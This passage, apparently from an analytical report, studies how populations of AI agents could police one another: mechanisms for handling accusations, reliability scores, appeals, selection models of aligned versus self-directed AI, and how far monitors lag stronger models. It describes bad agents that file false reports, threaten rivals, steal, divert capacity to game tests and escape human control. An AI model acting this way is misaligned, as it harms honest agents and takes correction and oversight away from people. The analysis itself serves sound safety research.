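Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms for deciding what to do with a report.

1. Naive: the platform removes every reported agent.
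2. Checked: a small language model, the verifier, looks at the reported agent's recent actions. The platform removes the agent only if the verifier finds a clear violation.
3. Backfire: this works like Checked, except that the platform removes the accuser if the verifier rejects the report.
4. RepVote: every agent has a reliability score that depends on how its earlier reports turned out. Each report adds the accuser's score to the suspicion against the target, and the verifier examines the case once suspicion reaches 0.67, the score of a new agent.
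5. EscRepVote: this works like RepVote, but a false report lowers the score by more than an accurate one raises it, and each further false report counts more heavily than the last.

They scored each mechanism on how well it removed bad agents while sparing good ones over the whole run. Removing agents at random scores 1, and higher is better. Each figure averages results from eight random seeds.

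| Environment and bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, hint of abuse | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
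| Chatbot, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot, hint of abuse | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishing, hint of abuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

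Even a weak verifier helped almost everywhere. Backfire did best against agents told to abuse reports, because they lied often and it removed them for it. But it did worse than chance against the fine-tuned chatbot agents, because it also removes good agents that file mistaken reports. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 cases and never scored below 1.77, which makes it the safest choice for someone who doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect. It also used less verifier compute than Checked did in 8 of the 12 cases.

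These scores come from populations in which half the agents were bad, so a mechanism can score well and still punish far too many innocent agents in a mostly honest population. Suppose a mechanism removes 60% of bad agents and 10% of good ones. In an evenly split population, 86% of the agents it removes are bad. In the running example, with 100 thieves among 10,000 agents, it would remove 60 thieves and 990 compliant agents, so only 6% of the agents removed would be bad.

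The experiment has other limits. Removal was the only sanction, agents were either good or bad, and none attacked the verifier. An agent that learned to fool the verifier could defeat every mechanism except Naive, which has no verifier and fails anyway. The scores count who was removed, so they don't show whether the threat of removal made any agent behave better.

### How false reports lower an accuser's reliability

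Under EscRepVote, an agent that has filed *a* accurate reports and *n* false ones has a reliability score of

(2 + *a*) / [3 + *a* + *k* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*)].

The constant *k* sets how heavily false reports count, and Ye and Steinhardt use *k* = 3. A new agent's score starts at 2/3 (0.67). One false report adds 3 to the denominator, lowering the score to 2/6 (0.33). A second adds 6 more, lowering it to 2/12 (0.17). RepVote adds only 1 to the denominator for each false report.

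| False reports | Score under RepVote | Score under EscRepVote | Accurate reports needed to return to 0.67 (RepVote) | Accurate reports needed to return to 0.67 (EscRepVote) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 | 36 |

An accuser with a score below 0.67 can't trigger a check alone, but two accusers with scores of 0.33 can trigger one together. Under RepVote, an agent can offset each lie with two accurate reports, so it can lie in 100 out of 300 reports and still finish with a score of at least 0.67. Under EscRepVote, it can lie in only 9 of the 300.

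The escalating penalty also lowers the scores of honest enforcers that report often. If an enforcer is wrong in one report out of 20, its score drops below 0.67 by its sixth mistake, after about 120 reports. Any agent with a constant error rate, however low, eventually sees its score fall towards zero. Runs of 15 rounds are probably too short for this to matter, but a permanent enforcement system would gradually stop counting reports from its most active members. Letting old mistakes expire would prevent this, but it would also let a liar regain its score by waiting.

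A liar that can return under a new name can start again sooner, because every new agent begins with a score of 0.67. The score therefore works only if enforcers can link an agent to its earlier identities and copies.

### Punishing cooperators and taking revenge

People sometimes punish cooperators even when they can see what everyone did. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. As in the Bonn experiment, students played ten rounds in groups of four and could spend 1 token to deduct 3 from another player, but here all the information was accurate. In some cities, players punished free riders no more harshly than people who had contributed as much as the punisher or more. In others, they hardly punished such contributors at all.

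Average contributions ranged from 29% to 90% of what players received, and were lower in cities where players punished cooperators more. In those cities, punishment also did less to make low contributors give more. Revenge was probably one motive, since players who were punished in one round punished cooperators more in the next.

*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* points out that such comparisons between societies show only a correlation. Its experiment varied how common cooperation was, and more cooperation led to more punishment of cooperators. Low cooperation may therefore result from punishing cooperators rather than cause it.

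The effect of punishment also depends on the structure of the game. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, confirmed in southern Europe that punishing cooperators undermines cooperation in the standard game. But when the smallest contribution determined what the whole group received, punishment raised contributions substantially and players used it less. This fits the results from the simulated lake, where even bad agents stood to benefit from stopping offenders.

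Players who know who punished them can also retaliate. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, added a stage in which players saw who had punished them and could reduce the punisher's income. In groups that changed every round, players retaliated against about a quarter of 136 punishments. Punishment raised average contributions only from 3.6 to 3.8 units out of 20 when players could retaliate, compared with 6.9 to 10.4 in a control session where they could not. The samples were small, with 36 people in the sessions that allowed retaliation. The published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008), concludes that cooperators punished free riders less when they risked retaliation. Cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did without punishment.

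Retaliation doesn't always have this effect. In a similar game studied by Andrighetto et al., players kept the same label from round to round. Those who could communicate contributed and earned more than those who couldn't, whether or not the game allowed retaliation.

Aligned agents are willing to punish violators even when doing so harms them, so fear of retaliation alone shouldn't stop them, but retaliation can still remove them. If each report carries a 5% chance that the accused agent gets the enforcer wrongly excluded, about half the enforcers will be gone after 14 reports each, and those that report most often will tend to go first.

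Hiding the accuser's name reduces the risk of retaliation. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, agents saw who had been removed but not who had reported them. Some bad agents still threatened competitors or asked other agents to report those competitors. Secrecy also makes it harder for an innocent agent to show that its accuser had a motive to lie. One compromise is to show the accused agent the evidence but tell only the verifier who sent it.

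### What to check before giving agents power to punish

The verifier should be able to examine records that neither the accuser nor the accused can change, and it should run on a different model from both. Before enforcers rely on it, testers should give it staged thefts, innocent conduct that looks suspicious, and forged evidence. To show with 95% confidence that it convicts fewer than 0.09% of innocent agents, they need about 3,300 innocent cases with no wrongful convictions. If that is impractical, enforcers should plan for a higher error rate and use lighter sanctions.

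An accuser should expect to lose more than it gains from a false report. Suppose an agent would gain 5 units from a rival's removal, and the verifier upholds 10% of false reports. A false report then gains the agent 0.5 units on average. If it must put down a 1-unit deposit, which it forfeits when the verifier rejects the report, it expects to lose 0.4 units overall by lying. An honest accuser whose reports the verifier wrongly rejects 20% of the time loses an average of only 0.2 units per report. If enforcers excluded it after a rejected report, as in Backfire, it would lose 20. The deposit has to grow with the gain, so if the rival's removal were worth 50 units, the deposit would have to exceed about 5.6.

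A deposit won't deter a thief from making false accusations if it already expects exclusion and has nothing more to lose. Enforcers could ignore all reports from agents under investigation, but then an agent could easily silence a witness by falsely accusing it. It is safer to accept those reports and act on them only after an independent check.

Enforcers also need a way to reverse their mistakes. In the example, an agent loses 100 units if it is permanently excluded. If an appeal restores it after two rounds, it loses only two rounds of income, worth about 17 units, which enforcers could repay from fines and forfeited deposits. The appeal should go to a person or to a model that took no part in the first decision. Guilty agents will appeal too, so enforcers' sanctioning capacity also depends on how many appeals they can hear.

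Whether enforcers sanction an agent before or after its appeal should depend on whether they can undo the sanction. When stolen money could disappear within hours, they can freeze an account first and hear the appeal afterwards, because unfreezing it restores most of what an innocent agent lost. Deleting an agent's memory or the only copy of its weights can't be undone, so enforcers should suspend the agent and keep a sealed copy until the appeal is over. They should be similarly careful about limiting how much an agent can copy itself, because a wrongly restricted agent falls behind its competitors during the appeal, and lifting the limit doesn't give back the copies it would have made.

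## Keeping enforcement sufficient as agents multiply and gain independence

If enforcers measure every quantity in the running example and find that theft is unprofitable, that finding holds only for the population they measured, at that time. Agents may multiply faster than the people who hear their appeals, learn to manage without the partners that would boycott them, or become more capable than the monitors watching them. Any of these changes could make theft profitable again, even if nobody relaxes a rule.

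### When agents outgrow the help people can give

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao work out the range of penalties that favours compliance and how long-run selection acts when people reward aligned conduct. In the part of their model on rewards, human responses drive selection, and aligned agents do not monitor or sanction anyone.

In each cycle of training and deployment, all instances of a model family fail at once with probability *p*, perhaps because they share a flaw or a data centre. They then need someone to restore them. People restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. As before, serving people takes a fraction *c* of an aligned instance's resources in normal cycles.

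Serving people therefore works like insurance. A family that does without it grows faster in normal times, but a single failure can wipe out many cycles of growth. Selection favours families that insure themselves in part, with some instances serving people and the rest copying themselves. If people offer no reward except restoration, the aligned share that selection favours is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s* + *R*) / (2*s* − 1),

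where *R* is the number of copies an instance can restore unaided, divided by the number that human help would add. A result below zero means that no alignment survives. The formula requires people to judge better than chance.

Suppose the chance of failure is 2% per cycle and alignment uses 10% of resources. If people never misjudge an instance and instances can't recover unaided, selection favours an aligned share of 20%. The share drops to about 8% if people judge correctly 90% of the time, and to zero if their accuracy is below about 86%.

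Now suppose people can restore only a fixed total number of copies after each failure. As the AI population grows, each instance gets less help and *R* rises. The table starts from a value of 0.02, with people still judging perfectly.

| AI population | Unaided recovery relative to human help (*R*) | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.02 | 18.0% |
| 5 times as large | 0.10 | 10.2% |
| 10 times as large | 0.20 | 0.4% |
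| 11 times as large | 0.22 | 0% |

Growth in the number of AI agents removes their reason to comply, even if no individual agent becomes more capable. The loss is permanent if the AI population can keep growing without human help. In a simulation where growth depended on human help, failures repeatedly shrank the population, and alignment returned each time.

Enforcement by aligned agents need not suffer the same dilution, because the enforcers are software and can multiply as the population grows. Any part of enforcement that stays fixed, such as the number of appeals people can hear, will still be diluted. Suppose enforcers sanction 179 of the 10,000 agents in each period, as in the earlier case with 99 wrongful convictions, and people can hear 200 appeals. If the population doubles, enforcers sanction 358 agents, and if all of them appeal, people can hear only 56% of the cases.

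Some kinds of help can be shared without being used up. Lo and Zhao also consider failures that one software patch can fix in every copy. Similarly, a list of excluded agents works as well for a million readers as for a thousand, but each new accusation needs its own investigation.

### When agents can recover alone

*R* can also rise because agents become more independent. With the same 2% and 10% figures, alignment disappears once an instance can restore about a fifth as many copies as human help would add, even if people judge perfectly. This limit is *p* / [(1 − *p*) × *c*], so it falls when failures are rarer or alignment is a greater disadvantage.

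The change can also be sudden. Lo and Zhao consider a model family that can use resources to serve people or to invest in its own recovery. In one of their cases, selection favours an aligned share of about 45% as long as serving people brings back more copies per unit of resources. Once investment brings back more, the share drops straight to zero. The family still uses about 4.5% of its resources for protection, but people get nothing from it.

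This result also applies to a boycott, which likewise depends on agents needing something that others can withhold. At a detection rate of 0.8, full exclusion stops deterring theft once the payments agent, working alone, can replace half of what it would lose by being excluded. At a detection rate of 0.5, exclusion stops deterring theft once the agent can replace a fifth. Restricting an agent's computing supply may remain effective for longer than refusing to trade with it, unless the agent acquires its own hardware.

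### When the penalties end

Penalties can fill a population with aligned agents, but they don't change which agents do best once the penalties stop. Suppose people then treat aligned and self-directed instances alike. In every normal cycle, the ratio of fully aligned to fully self-directed instances is multiplied by 1 − *c*. If alignment costs 5% and failures are rare, after 50 cycles the ratio has fallen to

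0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.077

of its starting value. Fifty cycles take 25 years if each lasts six months.

This decline is hard to see at first when a large majority of instances are aligned. If there are 99 aligned instances for each self-directed one at the start, the aligned share is still 88% after 50 cycles, but it falls to 37% after 100 and 4% after 150. Someone who looked only at the first 50 cycles might conclude that the norm no longer needed enforcing.

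Lo and Zhao found a similar delay in simulations where people kept favouring aligned instances after penalties ended. Over the first 50 cycles, the average aligned share stayed at or above 87% in three cases where it eventually fell to 48%, 38% and 20%. The median time to approach those levels ranged from 600 to 2,200 cycles.

Erosion applies to aligned agents more directly than the other results do, because it doesn't depend on who imposed the penalties. It is faster for enforcers if enforcement uses up their own resources. If enforcing takes another 2% of their resources and nobody replaces them, the ratio of enforcers' resources to those of self-directed agents falls to about 2.7% of its starting value in 50 cycles.

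People could lose the power to penalise AI agents without deciding to give it up. In an extension of the model, people can impose penalties only to the extent that they can still manage without AI. Staying independent is worthwhile mainly because AI systems sometimes fail. In one example, independence reduces people's growth by 30%, and compliance prevails only if at least 40% of people remain independent. Selection among people keeps that many independent only if the chance of a serious AI failure exceeds 12% per human generation. More reliable AI could therefore weaken control over AI, unless institutions fund independence that individuals have no reason to maintain. They could, for example, fund regular drills in which people take over payments or shut down agents.

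### When some alignment is too little

Selection can preserve some alignment without preserving enough of it for people. Lo and Zhao add a human population that grows at rate *n* without AI. Each unit of exposure to aligned activity raises human growth by *b*, and each unit of exposure to self-directed activity lowers it by *k*. Exposure rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to people, up to a limit *E*. For human growth to stay positive as AI becomes abundant, the aligned share must exceed

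(*k* − *n*/*E*) / (*b* + *k*).

If aligned activity does twice as much good as self-directed activity does harm, and exposure has no limit, the required share is one third, so the 18% in the first row of the dilution table is too little. The AI population would still perform some services for people, but it would do more harm than those services could offset. If the AI population can also outgrow people without their help, human numbers eventually fall towards zero. If instances can't recover at all without people, human decline weakens the AI population too, which keeps human numbers from reaching zero in the model.

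Lo and Zhao tested how demanding the threshold is by drawing 400,000 combinations of illustrative parameters. Selection favoured enough alignment in 2.4% of them. Improving the accuracy of human judgement raised the figure to about 10%, and giving a 20% bonus in normal cycles to the instances people judged to be aligned raised it to 36%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Lo and Zhao chose, so they are not probabilities of survival, but they suggest that steady rewards for good conduct can help much more than rescue after rare disasters.

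The numerical threshold doesn't apply to enforcement by aligned agents, because it comes from assumptions about human population growth. But the same problem arises with offences. If people can absorb 100 thefts per period, the highest theft rate they can absorb falls from 1% to 0.01% as the population grows from 10,000 agents to a million. Enforcers who kept the rate at 1% would report no change while thefts rose to 10,000 per period.

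### When others' defection makes honest work pay less

Markets discipline agents to some extent without any enforcers, because an agent that neglects its work loses the income from it. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a November paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models how far this goes. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which divide it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. An agent values both its firm's expected profit and its score on the unauthorised task. It diverts capacity until

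*m* × profit from one more unit of useful work = score from one more unit of diversion,

where *m* is the share of profit that people expect to keep after possible disasters.

If many agents divert capacity, useful AI work becomes scarce. Firms then need fewer workers to work alongside it, so wages fall and each remaining unit of useful AI work earns more. This gives agents a reason to return to useful work. But diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that affects many firms at once, for example if agents damage systems the firms share. Such a disaster reduces firms' income but not the agents' scores. As other agents divert more capacity, *m* falls and each agent gains less from useful work.

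In Pinter's example, this second effect is strong enough to produce three equilibria. The last two columns follow from the example's formulas.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of a common disaster | Share of profit people expect to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 18% |
| 87% | 99% | 2% |

Agents with the same aims can settle at either 3% or 87% diversion. A third equilibrium, between these two, is unstable if agents expect others to repeat their last choices, because a small rise in diversion then leads to a larger one.

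Getting back to low diversion is harder than staying there. If agents valued their scores about 18% more, the low-diversion equilibrium would disappear and they would move to high diversion. Undoing that increase would not bring them back. The value they place on scores would have to fall to about 27% below its original level before high diversion stopped being an equilibrium.

Pinter also asked four language models for plausible parameter values. All twelve of their central assessments gave a single equilibrium, with diversion between about 1% and 7%. Common risk increased diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points. These values are guesses, and two of the 36 scenarios the models supplied implied disaster probabilities of about 68% and 83%. The evidence that markets could tip into high diversion is therefore theoretical.

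The same feedback could weaken exclusion in the running example, because exclusion takes away future income. Suppose so many agents steal that the payments agent expects only 60% of its future income to remain, regardless of its own behavior. Exclusion would then take away 60 units instead of 100, and the detection rate needed to deter the theft would rise from 0.40 to 0.67. The rate would stay at 0.40 if the 40 stolen units lost value in the same proportion.

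Pinter's model also gives a reason to watch how fast firms add AI capacity. With one sector and low diversion, firms install more capacity than is best for people because each ignores its effect on wages and the shared risk. Shifting some of that spending to verification raises human welfare. With two sectors, expanding one can reduce diversion in the other, so a blanket limit on capacity is not always the best policy.

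### When defectors catch up with the monitors

Enforcers who monitor with the strongest available models can keep that advantage only briefly. Since January 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models in general ability by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. That gap is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

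The lag in hacking ability seems somewhat longer. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* later reported that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

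These lags matter because nobody can recall an open-weight model, and no single developer can limit how often people copy it. The lags also limit how long enforcers can rely on the same model. If enforcers adopt the best closed model and keep it for a year, defectors running open-weight models may match its general ability after about four months and surpass it for the rest of the year. Defectors running the newest closed models could surpass it sooner.

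A gap in ability reduces detection more in some tasks than in others. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimated how often weaker models could successfully oversee stronger ones in four games, using chains in which each model oversees a more capable one. The gap was 400 Elo points, a lead that would normally let a chess player score about ten points for each one the opponent scores.

| Game | Successful oversight |
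|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. If monitors caught 10% of thefts, deterring the payments agent would require a loss of more than 400 units, four times the loss from exclusion. At 51.7%, a loss of 78 units would be enough. These rates come from games with 2025 models, so enforcers would need to test their own monitors before using them as detection rates.

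A highly capable model can still be a poor monitor. In Xu's data-leak tests, several of the most capable models were among the worst monitors, although with only nine monitors, the tests could have missed a moderate effect of ability. When Xu told models exactly what to compare, they scored 99.7% and 100%. A weaker monitor can therefore catch a stronger agent if someone has worked out what to check.

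### What to measure again

Enforcers can combine the main quantities into one margin:

margin = (*d* − *f*) × *x* × *L* − *g*,

where *x* is the enforcers' share of the agent's dealings. Theft doesn't pay while the margin is positive. In the table, each quantity worsens by 10% or less over a year, with *f* constant at 0.01.

| Quantity | At the start | A year later | Margin if only this changed |
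|---|---|---|---|
| Gain (*g*) | 40 | 44 | 11.3 |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 0.80 | 0.74 | 11.1 |
| Enforcers' share (*x*) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 10.6 |
| Loss from exclusion (*L*) | 100 | 92 | 10.9 |
| *All four together* | *Margin 15.3* | *Margin −1.0* | |

Each change uses up less than a third of the margin, but together they make theft profitable. Enforcers should therefore recalculate the whole margin for each kind of agent and breach whenever any quantity changes.

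- **Gain per defection.** Add up what an agent could take with its current access. The gain rises when agents receive larger accounts or when attacks become cheaper. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 turned published but unreleased Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each.
- **Detection on planted breaches.** Stage harmless thefts, including new kinds. With 200 of them, a measured rate of 80% is uncertain by about 5.5 points either way, so enforcers could miss a fall to 74%. With 1,000, the uncertainty is about 2.5 points.
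- **Enforcers' share of resources.** Measure how much of each agent's income, computing and tools enforcers can withhold. Cutting an agent off in a sealed environment shows how much it can still earn alone.
- **Backlog of unsanctioned cases.** Count proven cases that still await a sanction, and record how long the oldest has waited.

A backlog weakens deterrence even if enforcers eventually reach every case. Suppose they prove 60 cases per period but can remove only 50 agents. After 15 periods, 150 cases are waiting, and a newly caught thief keeps operating for three extra periods. If it values each period at 0.91 times the one before, the delay reduces its loss from 100 units to about 75. At a detection rate of 0.5, it then expects to lose less than 38 units, so theft is worthwhile.

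An empty backlog can also be a bad sign, because enforcers who stop noticing thefts have no cases to process. The monitors are failing if the backlog shrinks while they catch fewer of the breaches planted to test them.

Enforcers can also stop growth in the number of agents from using up the margin by allowing it only if enforcement capacity grows too. In the example, they can remove 50 agents per period from a population of 10,000. A company that wanted to run another 1,000 agents would have to fund the capacity to remove five more per period, including the related monitoring and appeals. The computing supplier could withhold computing power until that capacity was working.
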